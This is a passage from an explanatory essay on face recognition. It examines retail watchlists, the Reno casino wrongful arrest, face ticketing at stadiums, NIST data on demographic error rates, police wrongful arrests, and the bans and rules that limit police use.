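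He then described a customer who argues with a rude store clerk. Without face recognition, the customer feels bad for a while and the matter ends there. But if the store uses it, the clerk can add the customer's photo from the security footage to a watchlist, and a guard will approach the customer on the next visit. If the chain's stores share one list, this will happen at every branch. If the chain shares the list with other companies, the customer may also have trouble at stadiums and malls. Nobody has to tell the customer about the listing or hear an appeal.

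Stanley thought this would give clerks power even over customers they never listed, because people who knew about the watchlist would be less likely to stand up for themselves. More accurate software would not help the customer in his example or the man at the barbecue.

A company can use face recognition to settle a private quarrel, as Madison Square Garden in New York did. Its owner, James Dolan, used it to find and eject lawyers who worked for a firm that was suing him, including those not involved in the case. According to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, staff at Radio City Music Hall turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because of where she worked. The matches were correct, and Dolan didn't need to share a list with anyone because his companies control many arenas. No doorman could memorize the faces of everyone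 at a large law firm, though a spokesperson for the Garden responded to criticism by saying that people have always recognized one another's faces and that it now happens electronically.

The case of the drugstore chain Rite Aid is closer to Stanley's story about the clerk. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, barred the company from using face recognition for five years. Rite Aid's watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people, including some whom store staff had accused of shoplifting. The system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters, according to Lane. The FTC found that Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal the technology to customers or the media. In the 2018 survey, the company had refused to confirm or deny using face recognition.

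As with Mobile Fortify, a longer list means more false positives. At one wrong match per million pairs of strangers, a list of 20,000 photos would give each shopper who isn't on it about a 2 percent chance of setting off an alert. A store with 1,000 visitors a day would get about 20 false positives daily.

There is less evidence that companies share these lists, and neither the Garden nor Rite Aid is an example. In April 2018 Stanley wrote that stores were starting to share lists of accused shoplifters, but in 2026 he still described face recognition sharing networks as something that might emerge. He has better evidence that people struggle to clear their names. A British shopper wrongly accused of theft by a store learned that the video that cleared him had been three days from deletion. In New Jersey, a man who had made a mistake at a self-checkout said guards stopped him on a later visit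 and refused to show him the footage.

### Wegmans and the police

In early 2026 the news site Gothamist reported that the grocery chain Wegmans was scanning customers' faces in New York City. Stanley responded in an article for the ACLU, *Retailers Secretively Using Face Recognition to Spot "Persons of Interest"*, dated January 20, 2026 in the ACLU's list of his work. He was most alarmed that Wegmans also added people to its watchlist based on information from the police.

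Stanley argued that if enough chains did this, the police could locate almost anyone who went shopping. He compared such a network to Flock, a company whose license plate cameras local police had searched on behalf of immigration agents. A store might not know why the police wanted someone. He conceded that no network of stores was likely to have reached Flock's scale, and he had no evidence that Wegmans had helped with deportations.

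Wegmans said it used police information only case by case, for criminal or missing persons cases. West Side Spirit's *Wegmans Is Using Facial ID Technology on NYC Customers* quotes a company statement that the system identified only people "previously flagged for misconduct." These statements conflict, because a missing person may have done nothing wrong. Wegmans also said it did not share its face scans with third parties, but a store can call the police about a match without sending them a scan. KQED later reported that the ACLU had found Wegmans sharing information with the police, though Stanley had documented only the police giving information to the store.

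On September 17, 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police after its face recognition software mistook Jason Killinger for a man the casino had banned months earlier for sleeping there, according to a complaint by Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* describes body camera footage in which Officer Richard Jager conceded that Killinger might have a double but said the software reported a "100%" match. Jager arrested Killinger despite evidence of his real identity.

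A figure like that is normally the software's score for how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Stanley had criticized a Michigan skating rink for the same confusion after it ejected a Black teenager over a false "97 percent match."

Jager testified that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. After training on face recognition, he said he would not make the same decision again. The casino settled, and a judge let Killinger add the city to his suit over how it trained officers. The ACLU and the Innocence Project began supporting him in September 2026, as Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit*.

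Killinger has also asked for the names of 168 other people whom Reno police cited or transported after matches at the Peppermill. Conneller (2026) reports in *Wrongly Arrested Peppermill Casino Guest Seeks Names of 168 Others* that the city objects on privacy grounds and says only 16 of the incidents came before Killinger's arrest. Nobody has shown that any of the 168 matches was wrong, but given how many there were, the police appear to have acted on the casino's matches routinely.

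### The case for store cameras

Stores may already ban a thief and give guards a photo. Face recognition software can do the same job without relying on a guard's memory, and it can warn employees when someone who has threatened them returns. Wegmans says it uses the technology to protect customers and staff, and only in a "small fraction" of its stores, where the risk is higher. A singer's security team has an even stronger reason to look for known stalkers.

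A short list of people with documented incidents, a human check of every match and a right of appeal would meet many of Stanley's objections to watchlists, but stores would still scan everyone else's face and compare it with the list. Whether that is justified depends partly on how many alerts are false positives and how many thefts or assaults the system prevents, and retailers have not provided those figures. Stanley asked what percentage of Wegmans' alerts were false positives and whether the company even knew. Without this information, outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the harm to people whom the stores wrongly accuse.

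### Faces as tickets

At some National Football League (NFL) stadiums, fans can choose to give Ticketmaster a photo and enter by showing their face to a camera. Enrollment is voluntary, but Stanley (2024), in *Face Recognition Threatens to Replace Tickets, ID at Sports Events*, told fans to opt out. He distinguished face recognition used "by you" from face recognition used "on you." The image people use to unlock an iPhone stays on the phone, but a company holds the image they use to enter a stadium and can find other uses for it.

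People can replace a stolen credit card but not a face, and they show the same face to every company, so companies can easily combine their records on a person. Stanley also feared that many small individual choices would make face scans unavoidable for everyone. He had reason to worry, since an executive at one vendor, Wicket, said it planned to serve more than 40 stadiums and was already moving into conferences. An official with the Cleveland Browns wanted fans to use their faces as identification for tickets, food and merchandise.

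Vendors promise shorter lines. Stanley doubted that faces were much faster than barcodes, and said venues could shorten lines by hiring more staff. That is true, but hiring costs money, and some fans may reasonably prefer the camera. He also called it "a small step" from admitting people by face to banning them by face, and cited Madison Square Garden. But the Garden had introduced its scans for security, and he gave no example of a venue using photos from voluntary ticketing to ban someone. His objection is much weaker against a system that keeps the face template on the fan's own phone.

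### Notice, permission or a ban

Stanley's position has hardened since 2018, when he and Bitar asked for signs, permission and "sensible regulation," and told customters to take their business elsewhere in the meantime. By 2024 he wanted lawmakers and companies to reject face recognition for entry, even for people who agreed to it. The ACLU's 2014 framework would have allowed that use with written consent and an alternative.

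A 2021 New York City law requires businesses to disclose that they collect customers' biometric data and bars them from selling or sharing it, KEYT reports. The public learned about Wegmans' collection from the signs it put up to comply. But when Gothamist asked nearly 50 large retailers whether they used face recognition in the city, most declined to answer. Signs also do little for shoppers who have no other grocery store nearby. The ban on sharing data should make it harder for companies to pool their watchlists.

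Some lawmakers now want to go further. Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, has banned private companies from collecting biometric data, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026). A New York City bill would stop businesses open to the public from using biometrics to identify or verify customers, and let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. Because the bill covers verification, it would probably apply to face ticketing too, as Stanley wanted in 2024.

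By August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member City Council, but Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed it in November, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P. On November 13, after the council banned surveillance pricing, S.T.O.P. was still calling on the council to pass the face recognition ban.

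## Racial error rates and the case for banning police use

In their 2002 Tampa report, Stanley and Steinhardt worried about racial bias among camera operators, citing British operators who had disproportionately watched people of color. By 2017 Stanley was also worried about the software. He wrote that face recognition made more errors with African Americans, "raising the prospect of yet another racial injustice in our society," and also with women and children. He wanted the government to publish its algorithms so that outsiders could measure such differences. In November 2025, he pointed to innocent people, "virtually all Black," whom police had jailed over false matches.

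Three problems could have led to those arrests. The software may confuse Black people with one another more often than it confuses white people. Police may run more searches for Black suspects, or use galleries that hold a disproportionate number of Black faces. Officers may also trust a match too much, whatever the suspect's race. Fairer software would reduce the first problem, but it would not change whom police search for or how they treat the results.

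### Does the software err more on some groups?

In December 2019 NIST, which tests face recognition software for the US government, published a study of how errors differ by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and was, according to NIST, the first to look for such differences in one-to-many matching. NIST (2019) found that in many algorithms, but not all, false positive rates differed between groups, often by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates differed much less. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, summarized the pattern in the presentation *Face Recognition*, saying that false positives were more common among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young.

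These findings support Stanley's 2017 claim, but they matter more for police searches than for the airport gates he was writing about. An innocent traveler at a gate mainly risks a false negative, and false negative rates differed little between groups.

Vendors read the study differently. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, their trade group, the Security Industry Association (2020), pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had false match rates above 1 percent for any group when NIST tested them on mugshots. It added that search software from six suppliers had no detectable differences in false positives between groups. Those six suppliers' results are good evidence that large gaps are avoidable. The 1 percent figure is much less reassuring, because it applies to each pair of photos compared, so a search of 10,000 mugshots at that rate would bring up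 about 100 wrong people.

NIST last updated its table of group differences in March 2025, according to its *FRTE Demographics*. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) analyzed the results in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Among the ten best algorithms, the false positive rate for people born in West Africa averaged about 23 times the rate for people born in Eastern Europe. The rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. With the top algorithm, two strangers matched about once in 15,000 comparisons if they were Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 if they were West African women over 65.

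Grother's slides from June 2026 show that the problem persists. In one set of search results, the software returned a false positive for about 1 in 16 East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men.

The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and people born in West Africa are an imperfect proxy for Black Americans. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, and two photos of one person filed under different names will look like a false positive. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds only about a 1.5-fold difference between racial groups, though he has an interest in a low figure. On the other hand, NIST measures false positives on good photos, and the Federation found some evidence that the gap widens when the task is harder,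 as it is with surveillance footage.

Accuracy has improved much faster than fairness. Between 2020 and 2025, the best algorithms' error rate in searches of mugshots fell by a factor of five. In a gallery of 1.6 million, the best algorithm now misses a person who is there about once in 2,000 searches, with the threshold set so that about one in 300 searches for someone who isn't there produces a false positive. The Federation also followed eight companies over several versions of their software. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by race, sex and age, SenseTime's had grown, and the other four had mixed results. Some developers have narrowed the gap, but the best algorithms as a group are still far from closing it.

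Greater accuracy still helps everyone, because operators can raise the threshold without missing as many genuine matches. In a hypothetical example, police run a million searches for people who are not in the gallery, and the software reports a false positive in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 false positives. For a group with three times that rate, a million searches would produce 300. If police cut both rates tenfold by raising the threshold, the totals would fall to 10 and 30. The ratio would be the same, but the group would suffer 20 extra false positives instead of 200.

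### Who is in the gallery

The number of false positives also depends on whom police search for and whose photos they hold. Grother gives an example with two groups that the software never confuses with each other. The gallery holds 20,000 photos of people in group A and 80,000 of people in group B. The software wrongly matches two strangers in group A once in 100,000 comparisons, and two in group B once in 10 million. A thousand searches for people in each group would then produce about 200 false positives in group A and 8 in group B. The error rate per comparison is 100 times higher for group A, but group A gets only 25 times as many false positives because the gallery holds a quarter as many photos of its members.

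The makeup of mugshot databases can increase the number of false positives for Black people. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) cites a 2020 ACLU study which found that Black people are more likely to be in these databases because police arrest them more often for minor crimes, and that police cameras are disproportionately in Black and brown neighborhoods. Even software with equal error rates would produce more false positives for a group with more faces in the database. But a direct test of the claim would require data on how many searches police run for suspects of each race, which neither finding provides.

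In 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, by comparing photos of members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent for law enforcement. It added that a gallery with too many people of color would itself produce more false matches for members of color.

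Amazon was right that the test could not isolate bias in the algorithm. But if police mugshot galleries are unbalanced too, the ACLU's gallery was a realistic choice. The ACLU also replied, fairly, that an unsafe default threshold is dangerous when users get little guidance.

### From a match to an arrest

Under the usual police rule, a match is only a lead, and officers must confirm it in some other way. The rule matters because many searches use no threshold. As Grother explains, the software can return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all eight are innocent, and the person reviewing the list has to reject them.

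The Federation of American Scientists reports that human reviewers miss many of the software's errors because the faces that confuse software tend to confuse people too. People are also worse at recognizing faces of races other than their own, so a human check may add racial bias.

In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), the ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler argued that officers who follow the warning and investigate further can make matters worse by asking a witness. The software picks out someone who looks like the culprit, and officers put that person's photo in a lineup with others who look less similar. The witness naturally chooses the lookalike, which seems to confirm the match but only repeats the software's mistake.

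Yu and Wessler (April 2026) blame such lineups for at least seven wrongful arrests in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*. They list 14 people in all who are publicly known to have been wrongly arrested by US police after false matches, including Jason Killinger, the casino guest in Reno. The Federation counted at least nine in March 2026.

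The 14th was Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In 2021 military police checking IDs at a base found that she was wanted for bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the culprit to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face recognition search and sent back her name. Detectives compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. They did not check whether she had been in Maryland, and they did not tell the court about the search when they applied for a warrant. She spent six months in jail.

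Most of the 14 are Black, but the proportion has fallen as more cases have come to light. In January 2024, the ACLU (2024) told the federal government that every known case involved a Black person. A year later, Fortune reported seven out of eight. Yu and Wessler say only "most." Williams is white, and so is Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother whom police jailed for nearly six months over a fraud in North Dakota. Stanley's "virtually all Black" therefore describes the early cases better than the current list.

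An error rate can't be calculated from the list. It leaves out wrongful arrests that nobody has discovered, and Williams's case took about five years to become public. Calculating a rate would also require the total number of searches, or of arrests that followed them. New York's police made 2,878 arrests through face recognition in the first five years they used it, but that figure doesn't show how many were mistakes. The race of the 14 people doesn't measure bias in the software either. If police ran most of their searches for Black suspects, most of the people they wrongly arrested would probably be Black even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

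### The case for rules instead of bans

Police have solved crimes with face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police credit face recognition cameras with 100 arrests, including that of a suspected kidnapper, and police in New Delhi used the software to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has used it to identify sex trafficking victims. Arrest totals don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway, but a ban would probably leave some victims unidentified.

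A ban would also leave police to identify people in grainy photos by eye. Grother rates software as far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained.

The Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers consulted Stanley and Wessler as well as Grother and Klare, would rely largely on strict rules. It suggests that only trained staff run searches, that they reject poor images, and that police record each search and tell defendants about it. New York's police already send requests to a specialist unit that can refuse a bad photo, and under their policy a match does not establish probable cause for an arrest. The Federation quotes a commentator who thinks it is "stunningly easy" to prevent most discriminatory effects by requiring confirmation of a match, but it is less optimistic about human checks and would keep bans available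 for the riskiest uses.

Stanley replies that officers and departments have broken their promises to treat matches only as leads, and there is good evidence for this. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described. In another case, a surveillance image was too poor to search, so a detective used a photo of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect seemed to resemble. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 and never investigated his alibi. The city's police chief at the time called the arrest "sloppy, sloppy investigative work."

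These failures justify stricter rules but not, by themselves, a ban. Requiring evidence independent of the suspect's appearance, such as fingerprints or proof of where the person was, would have prevented several of the arrests. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

### Would accurate, unbiased software be acceptable?

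Stanley would oppose live face recognition on city streets even if the software never made a mistake. He explains why in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026). The city's police had worked with Project NOLA, a private organization run by a former officer, Bryan Lagarde. Axios reported in *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition* (2025) that the network had more than 200 cameras. Stanley gives a total of 5,000, of which only the newer ones have face recognition.

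Such a system can alert police when someone on a watchlist walks past. It can also find every recording of a person from the past 30 days and reconstruct where that person went. In principle, it can also show whom the person regularly meets, though Stanley had no evidence that Project NOLA was doing this automatically. These uses become more intrusive as accuracy improves. Matthew Wollenweber, a researcher who obtained police records about the program, told Stanley that staff had added people to the watchlist because they were connected on social media to an apparent gang member.

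Lagarde says he was open about using face recognition from the start. In WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, he describes giving police detailed evidence of drug dealing and of who is armed, rather than a vague suspicion. Such evidence may be valuable, but it doesn't address Stanley's objection that a private operator was deciding whom to track without public oversight.

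Stanley called live face recognition a break with 25 years of restraint since the Tampa trial, but he overlooked Virginia Beach, where police were still using such a system in 2003. He acknowledged that American police almost always use face recognition to identify a suspect in a photo. His argument about tracking is much weaker against that use, because a search for one robber's face does not record where everyone else went that day.

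An accurate photo search can still do harm if police choose the wrong people to identify. Six federal agencies used face recognition during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, though they said they were looking only for people suspected of breaking the law. The ACLU lists two articles by Stanley on laws against wearing masks in public, *America's Mask Bans in the Age of Face Recognition Surveillance* (2019) and *States Dust Off Obscure Anti-Mask Laws to Target Pro-Palestine Protesters* (2024). Protesters who are barred from covering their faces have little protection from cameras that can identify them, and better software leaves them with even less.

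The ACLU has made demands that fairer software could satisfy. When it sued Detroit on behalf of Robert Williams in 2021, it sought a halt to face recognition only until the technology no longer "misidentifies individuals at materially different rates" by race, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU seeks to make facial recognition use by police a civil rights issue*. Stanley's objection to tracking would still apply to fairer software. If developers closed the racial gap in error rates, people who want a ban because of bias would have to decide whether they also object to accurate recognition.

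### What the limits do

Lawmakers and courts can limit police use in several ways:

- A ban forbids police to use the technology at all, unless lawmakers repeal it. San Francisco and Boston have bans.
- A moratorium halts use until lawmakers decide whether and how to allow it. Members of Congress have proposed one for the federal government.
- A warrant rule makes police persuade a judge before they run a search. Montana and Utah have such rules.
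- A rule against arrest on a match alone leaves police free to search, but they need other evidence before they arrest anyone. Detroit goes further under its settlement with Williams: officers may not request an arrest warrant based only on a match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law.

Requiring a warrant limits face recognition searches but doesn't make their matches more accurate. The Detroit rule does more to prevent wrongful arrests, though police can still identify people who have done nothing wrong.

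Stanley has endorsed a moratorium. In a February 2020 article, he wrote that the ACLU was calling on Congress to "press pause" on face recognition for law enforcement and immigration enforcement. In 2025 he argued that scanning a face during a street stop is like taking a fingerprint and should follow the same rules. He cited a court ruling, in an ACLU case, that police may not take fingerprints in such a stop even if they reasonably suspect a crime. In 2026 he called for an end to the New Orleans program. He has cited local bans as a sign of public opposition, but in these articles he did not ask for a permanent ban on every police search. The Detroit settlement came from an ACLU lawsuit, and Yu and Wessler, rather than Stanley, presented it as a model.

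In April 2026, Yu and Wessler counted more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that ban police use of face recognition. At least five states restrict it without banning it: Indiana, Maryland, Montana, Utah and Vermont. Maryland allows searches only for certain serious crimes and requires police to tell the defense about the searches.

Virginia has lifted a ban on local police use of face recognition, and Vermont has loosened a nearly complete one. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, partly because of the risk of false positives for Black people, according to EPIC's *Project Dystopia*. Two years later the city allowed searches in specific violent-crime cases but, as the ACLU notes, kept its ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

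There is little evidence about whether these limits work, and New Orleans is a discouraging example. Police used Project NOLA's live system for two years despite the ban on surveillance, and announced a pause in 2025 only when the Washington Post was investigating. Emails show that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde that November. The department dismissed a complaint about this, saying such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley thinks the practice has probably continued but admits he has no proof. The city council did, however, decline to pass a law endorsing the program.

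Detroit's record is more encouraging but inconclusive. The ACLU's list includes three wrongful arrests there, the latest in February 2023, and none since the settlement. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and others may take years to become known.

A law that covers only searches by police leaves out private searches, which can also lead to arrests. The match that sent Kimberlee Williams to jail came from a stranger on an email list, and the one in Reno came from a casino. To prevent arrests like these, a ban would also have to cover results that police receive from others.
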